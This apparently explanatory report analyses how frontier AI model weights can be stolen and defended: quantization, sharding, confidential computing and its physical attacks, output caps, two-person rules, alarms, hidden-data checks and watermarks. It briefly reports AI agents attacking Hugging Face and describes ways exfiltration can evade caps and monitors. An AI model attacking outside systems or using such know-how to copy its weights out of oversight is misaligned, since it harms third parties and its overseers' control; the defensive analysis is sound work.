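Quantization hardly helps a thief who can copy the weights directly from a server. Either version fits on one disk, and someone with the eight minutes needed to copy the quantized version probably also has the half hour needed for the full-precision one. The person who leaked the quantized Miqu files would have had little more trouble with the 138 GB original. Locked rooms and blocked ports protect against this kind of theft equally well at any precision. Brown and colleagues excluded it from their study.

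Size is decisive for a thief copying the weights over a network, because a larger file takes proportionally longer to copy and each extra day is another chance of detection. A copy already quantized to 4 bits saves the thief from having to compress it. If the developer serves the model at 16 bits, an intruder who can run programs on the server can compress the weights there, though someone may notice the extra work. A developer that keeps serving at 16 bits to protect the weights would therefore pay for up to four times the memory and gain protection only against intruders who can read files but can't run much on the machine.

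Quantization helps the third thief most, but this thief also has the least need to find a copy that is already quantized, since anyone with the full file can shrink it later with free software. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reported that another developer had run Kimi K2 Thinking on two Mac Studio desktops with 512 GB of memory each. It produced about 15 tokens a second, fast enough for one person to read along. QuantTrio's *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit* reduces most of the 2.8-trillion-parameter model to 2.5 bits per weight so that it runs on a single server with eight chips. The need for expensive hardware therefore discourages casual leakers less than the 2 TB figure suggests.

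### A whole model on one node

Quantization can also make a complete copy easier to reach. At 16 bits, each of two nodes holds half of the trillion-parameter model. At 4 bits, the whole model fits on one 1,536 GB node with about 1,000 GB to spare. A company can then run its 300 replicas on 300 nodes instead of 600, but each node holds a complete copy of the weights.

Suppose each node has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a break-in each year, and no node can fetch weights it doesn't hold. If the model is split in two, a thief must break into at least one node holding each half, and the chance of that is about 0.09 per cent a year. If every node holds the complete model, one break-in is enough, and the chance is 3 per cent. Storing the complete model on each node halves the number of machines but makes theft about 34 times as likely.

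Splitting a model across nodes doesn't make it harder to steal if one stolen password opens every node, or if each node can read the complete file from storage. A company that has closed off both routes can keep the benefit of splitting by spreading the 4-bit model over two nodes, even though it would fit on one. Each node then has enough free memory to run half of a second replica, so the company needs no extra machines, but the chips have to exchange data over the slower links between servers.

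## Measures that slow the growth of exposure

A company can reduce the risk of theft by keeping fewer readable copies of a model, lowering the chance that each one leads to a theft, reducing the weaknesses they share, limiting how many people can take a copy alone, and catching thieves sooner. It can also split the model over two nodes, so that a thief who breaks into one gets only half. For a growing service, the most useful measures are those that keep exposure from rising as the company adds replicas, sites and staff.

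### Approval for each new copy

At SL3, RAND expects a company to keep its weights in a few centrally managed places, such as one each for training, research and production. Each request for another full copy, for example to set up a new data centre, needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. The approval covers a fixed number of copies, and the company monitors and records the copying.

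The fleet in the earlier example, which replaces its 300 replicas every week, creates 15,600 replicas a year, or about 43 a day. No executive could properly review 43 requests a day. Under a workable version of the rule, executives would instead approve locations and limits, such as one stored file and up to 60 running replicas in a region. Software could then start and stop replicas freely, but an attempt to start a 61st would fail and alert the security team. The limit has to stay close to what the region needs, because if a region runs 40 replicas under a limit of 60, a thief could start 20 more without triggering an alert.

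Requiring approval for copies mainly prevents forgotten copies and removes few of the copies that the service needs. Forgotten copies can matter more than needed ones. In an earlier example, three forgotten copies carried more risk than 400 tracked ones. If each approval has an end date, archived copies of retired models stop adding copy-years.

The rule works only if people cannot copy the weights without asking. SL3 therefore ends direct read access for nearly everyone, including authorised researchers, except on an isolated network. RAND suggests two functions that would still let trusted researchers train the model further without giving them the weights. One runs an input through the model and returns its last layer's output. The other takes the corrections that training produces and passes them back through the model.

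### How confidential computing removes readable copies

Confidential computing also limits exposure by making copies of the weights unreadable to the people who run the machines. It depends on a check called attestation. When a machine starts, its processor computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the software in a protected area of memory and signs it with the chip's own private key. A key service run by the developer checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved programs. If the signature is valid and the hash is on the list, the service sends the key to the weights, encrypted so that only the protected area can open it. Any change to the program changes the hash, so the service does not send the key to a modified program.

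In the earlier fleet of five regions and 200 nodes, the company could have up to 207 complete files, 200 of them on the nodes' own disks. With confidential computing, a node administrator would find only encrypted files and memory. The master checkpoint and the machines that convert it would still be readable unless the company protected them in the same way.

The risk then moves to the key service and the list of approved programs. Suppose each node has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a break-in per year, confidential computing stops nine out of ten intruders from reading the weights, and the key service adds a yearly risk of 0.3 per cent. These figures are invented:

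| Nodes | Exposure without confidential computing | Exposure with it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 200 | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| 400 | 3.9% | 0.7% |

In this example, a small fleet gains nothing, but a large one gains a lot and can double in size while its exposure rises by only 0.2 percentage points.

Attestation shows which program is running, but an approved program can still have flaws, such as those that vLLM's developers fixed in 2025 and 2026. An intruder who exploits one may be able to act inside the protected area. RAND therefore requires audited, signed code that can output nothing except the model's response. RAND expected popular machine-learning software to fail a strict security review because such software depends on many other programs.

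RAND also calls for each machine to generate its key inside the protected area and keep it there. A central key service does not meet that condition. To comply, a company would have to encrypt the weights separately for every machine, which would make it harder to start replicas quickly.

Almost all the experts RAND consulted agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, but in 2024 they did not consider it ready for production. The main objection is that, according to RAND, the versions for GPUs, the chips that run most large models, had no protection against physical attacks.

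Academic teams have since demonstrated such attacks on server processors. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors with less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory. They included keys that Intel chips use for attestation, which let whoever holds one make an unprotected machine look protected. The researchers showed that this could also undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing for GPUs. Intel and AMD say their products are not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind.

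These attacks help a dishonest technician, a government that seizes a server, or a customer who runs the model on its own premises, but not a remote hacker or an administrator who never enters the building. Confidential computing is therefore weakest where a developer would most like to rely on it. One forged attestation could also release a key that decrypts files at every site. A developer can limit that damage by using a different key in each region and releasing keys only to machines in its own inventory.

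For SL5, RAND proposes a specialised device that keeps the weights inside a tamper-proof enclosure and lets users only get answers from the model and do limited further training. RAND knew of no such device in 2024, and it did not settle how a company could copy weights between devices fast enough to meet a sudden rise in demand.

### Output-rate limits

Other measures make it harder for an intruder who has reached the weights to carry them away. At SL4, RAND calls for hardware limits on how much data can leave, such as low-capacity cables, because an intruder who controls the software could switch off a limit set there. The limit applies to all the connections of a location together, and a location can be a single machine or a whole data centre. RAND gives 5 per cent of the weights' size per year as an example, but says that the right figure needs more research.

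Because every location holds the same weights, a thief can take a different part from each. Twenty locations that each let out 5 per cent a year let out one full copy between them. If the weights are at 16 bits and the thief takes them at 4, a quarter of the original size is enough, and five locations can supply it:

| What the thief takes | Share of the original size | Locations needed for one copy in a year | Time with one location |
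|---|---|---|---|
| Full 16-bit weights | 100% | 20 | 20 years |
| 4-bit version | 25% | 5 | 5 years |
| Version ten times smaller | 10% | 2 | 2 years |

These figures assume that the thief controls every location for the whole year and uses each location's entire allowance, leaving nothing for customers. The last row allows for tenfold compression, as RAND recommends. If the model were already stored at 4 bits and the cap were 5 per cent of that smaller size, the thief would again need 20 locations.

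A cap per location protects less as the fleet grows. If 300 replicas each counted as a location, a thief who controlled them all could take a 4-bit copy of the weights in about six days. To keep the protection constant, a company would have to divide one fixed allowance among all its locations, so each new location would reduce the others' share.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought they were an extremely useful way to prevent theft and would hardly disturb legitimate use. Others thought they would not work and would severely harm legitimate use.

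The amount of text an ordinary service sends out explains much of the disagreement. In the earlier example, a replica of a 2 TB model produces 5,000 tokens a second. At roughly 4 bytes per token, that is about 630 GB of text a year at full load, or 32 per cent of the model's size. A single replica would therefore exceed a 5 per cent cap about six times. A region with 60 replicas would send out about 38 TB a year, equal in size to about 19 copies of the model.

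A looser cap still helps. If the region's connection were capped at those 38 TB a year, about 104 GB could leave each day. A thief who could use a tenth of that would need 193 days to copy the full model and 48 days to copy a 4-bit version. Over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits a second, copying the full model would take 27 minutes. Limits therefore slow bulk copying, as the experts who value them argue, but the sceptics have a good case against a cap as low as 5 per cent for a busy service.

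A tight cap on outbound data is much harder to set when a company's models produce images and speech. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the machines that hold the language model's weights from those that send finished images and speech to users. The language model's machines then need to send out little more than text, so the company can cap their outbound data tightly.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" limits on data leaving the environments that hold weights. The company called this control more unusual and experimental than its others, but expected the limits to eventually become low enough that a thief would have great difficulty taking the weights before somebody noticed. Developing the limits also forced it to learn what data was leaving its systems and why.

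### Weaknesses that every site shares

A company can lower the shared risk by removing a shared system, shrinking its permissions or putting a second barrier behind it. Under RAND's test, each barrier has to hold even if all the others have failed. Testers attack each one separately, and if any one fails, they count the whole system as failed.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes changes the company made to its research clusters after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, the permissions that people or programs hold all the time. It also redesigned its networks so that one compromised program could not by itself reach the internet or other internal networks. The company was mainly trying to contain its own AI models, but the same barriers would obstruct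 a human thief.

Reducing standing privileges helps most against a thief with little time. An administrator who needs a permission for two hours a week, and holds it only during those hours, has it about 1 per cent of the time. A thief who steals the account at a random moment will probably not get the permission, though a patient thief can wait until it is next granted.

Fast patching also reduces the shared risk. RAND allows production systems 21 days to install security updates at SL2 and seven days to install critical ones at SL3. The shorter limit cuts the maximum time a known critical flaw can stay open by two-thirds, whatever the size of the fleet.

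### Two people for each dangerous step

Requiring a second person changes how risk grows with staff. The table uses the assumption from the AI 2027 security supplement that 0.5 per cent of privileged staff are compromised at any time, and treats people as independent:

| People with the permission | At least one compromised | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 0.4% | 0.01% |
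| 100 | 39% | 9% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 96% | 88% |

Requiring a second approver removes most of the risk when 20 people have access. When 1,000 people have access, it removes almost none on these figures, because at least two of them will nearly always be compromised. The company also has to limit the number of people with access.

The table overstates the danger because two compromised employees may work for different thieves and not know about each other. It also understates the danger, because a dishonest employee needs only a careless colleague. If approvers approve one request in five without reading it, one dishonest person who keeps asking will soon succeed.

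SL3 applies the same rule to every update to sensitive code. At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing a change to the software that handles the weights and putting it into use. Without the delay, a thief who had taken over two employees' computers could propose a change from one at night, approve it from the other and have the weights before anyone came to work.

Anthropic automated a two-person rule for access to weights. An employee must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request, and the permission then expires automatically. This makes one stolen account much less useful, though in its policy at the time the company did not commit to stopping insiders who could request such access.

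Anthropic requires additional reviews of some code changes and names teams responsible for the most important parts of the code. It uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, to save engineers time. An AI reviewer does not get tired or feel pressure to please a colleague, but a thief who finds a kind of change it misses can exploit that gap repeatedly. A human should therefore still read any change that could affect access to the weights.

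OpenAI has described a similar rule for its research systems, under which several people must approve code before it goes into the version the company deploys. The rule allows exceptions if other controls compensate for them. These exceptions deserve the same scrutiny as emergency rights, because a thief will look for them.

### Time to notice

Quick alarms protect weights only if the connection is also slow, because the amount a thief can copy before anyone responds is the connection speed multiplied by the response time. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. In that hour, a thief could copy a 2 TB model twice at 10 gigabits a second, but only 45 GB, or about 2 per cent of it, at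 100 megabits a second.

OpenAI's monitoring covers what AI models do during training and tests, not what employees or hackers do with files. It also takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI put at roughly 20 per cent of that used to run the monitored models.

A large fleet also lets a thief work faster. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of an intruder who takes one ten-thousandth of the weights from each of 10,000 servers before anyone can react. For a 2 TB model that is 200 MB per server, so an alarm on any single machine would not stand out. The company has to add up traffic across the whole fleet to detect the theft.

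Rinberg and colleagues propose a way to catch thieves who steal the weights slowly by hiding data in the model's answers. A language model picks each word partly at random, but the computer generates that randomness from a starting number called a seed. A second, trusted machine that knows the seed and the customer's prompt can check whether the model would have given that answer. The check must allow for tiny differences in arithmetic between runs, and a thief can hide data only within that allowance.

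In a test on a model with 30 billion parameters, the check left less than 0.5 per cent of the outgoing information usable for smuggling out weights. Rinberg and colleagues estimated that stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one day. If the result held for a much larger model, the thief in the 60-replica region would need about two and a half years to steal a 4-bit copy instead of 48 days.

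The trusted machines that check answers also need the weights, so the check adds copies. But these machines never have to answer customers directly, so the company can isolate them more strictly than the serving nodes. Checking an answer also takes less computing than writing it, because a machine can process a finished text all at once. The largest model in the experiments was small by current standards. The check covers only data hidden in answers, so it would not stop someone from stealing a disk that holds the weights.

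Decoys are a cheaper measure. RAND suggests placing a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee has reason to use, so that anyone who opens the file sets off an alarm. If three fakes sit beside one real copy and a thief cannot tell them apart, the thief has a three in four chance of opening a fake first. But many of RAND's experts thought decoys were ineffective. A well-informed insider would probably know which copy the service uses.

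### Marks that show which copy leaked

A forensic watermark can show where a stolen copy came from, though it does not prevent theft. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit message in one layer of a small model by changing randomly chosen weights very slightly. The message can record the time and the server. Adding it took a tenth of a second on one chip, so marking all 15,600 replicas in the earlier example would take 26 minutes of computing per year.

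The mark survived when Brown and colleagues trained the model further on 1.2 million tokens, and they recovered the message without errors. This was a mild test, because they had used 50 million tokens or more to repair their heavily compressed models. A thief who compressed the weights and retrained them would disturb the mark far more. They did not test whether someone could deliberately remove it.

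Individually marked copies have different checksums, so a company that uses checksums to confirm its files are genuine has to record one for each copy. A replica that loads its weights from another also copies that replica's mark unless the software adds a new one. If the mark sits in a single layer and a thief collects parts from several machines, the mark identifies only the machine that supplied that layer.

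Brown and colleagues considered watermarking the most promising of the three defences they studied, because it requires few resources and is reasonably robust. This assessment holds for leaks that become public, as Miqu did, but not for a copy that a state runs in secret.

The other two defences were weaker. One was to train a model so that its weights were harder to compress, but only by 3 to 10 per cent. A file 10 per cent larger would extend the 188-day theft in the earlier example to 207 days and lower the thief's chance of finishing from 83 to 81 per cent.

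The remaining defence regularly changes the weights without changing the model's answers, so that parts stolen at different times do not fit together. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker could easily undo most of this for a single layer. Undoing it across a whole model seemed much harder, so the defence may still slow a thief down.

### What companies say and what outsiders have checked

Anthropic has published more detail about its protections than the other large developers. It described more than 100 controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. It also requires partners that run its models to have equivalent controls, including code review by several people, safeguards against insiders and approval for access to deployed models. At the time, 5.2 per cent of its employees worked on security or related tasks, just above the 5 per cent minimum in its own standard.

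Anthropic reported that outside auditors reviewed the early design of these controls and suggested important improvements. It also holds several general security certificates that require audits, and hires specialists to attack its systems. All of this is the company's own account. A certificate such as ISO 27001 shows that a company manages security systematically, but not whether a thief could take the weights. Anthropic also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its remaining tasks, so some people or systems could still bypass the controls.

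OpenAI has said less about weights. According to VentureBeat, it said in October 2023 that it shared the weights of its unreleased and proprietary models with no outside company except Microsoft. In August 2026, when it could not rule out that its Astra model had critical hacking abilities, it announced "enhanced model weight protections and encryption". OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) also lists isolated test environments and restricted network access, and says the company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. It does not explain how the weight protections work or how many copies they cover.

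Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in February and September 2025, recommends security levels that refer to RAND's scale. The framework gives few details of how Google protects its own weights. In April 2025 Google and NVIDIA announced that customers would be able to run Google's Gemini models on their own premises, on NVIDIA machines with confidential computing. Physical attacks matter more in this arrangement than in any other.

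AWS has long said that its staff have no way to log in to its Nitro servers or read customers' memory on them. NCC Group, a security firm AWS hired, reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gap in that claim. The review covered rented servers in general, not the accounts in which AWS's Bedrock team runs other developers' models.

No independent test of any developer's weight protections appears to have been published in full. Such a test could be useful without revealing how the defences work. At SL4, RAND recommends that a company run software inside the protected area to keep trying to contact the outside world, and that a team try by hand to get data out. An outside team could run the same tests with a dummy file as large as the model and publish only how much of it left the building before somebody noticed.
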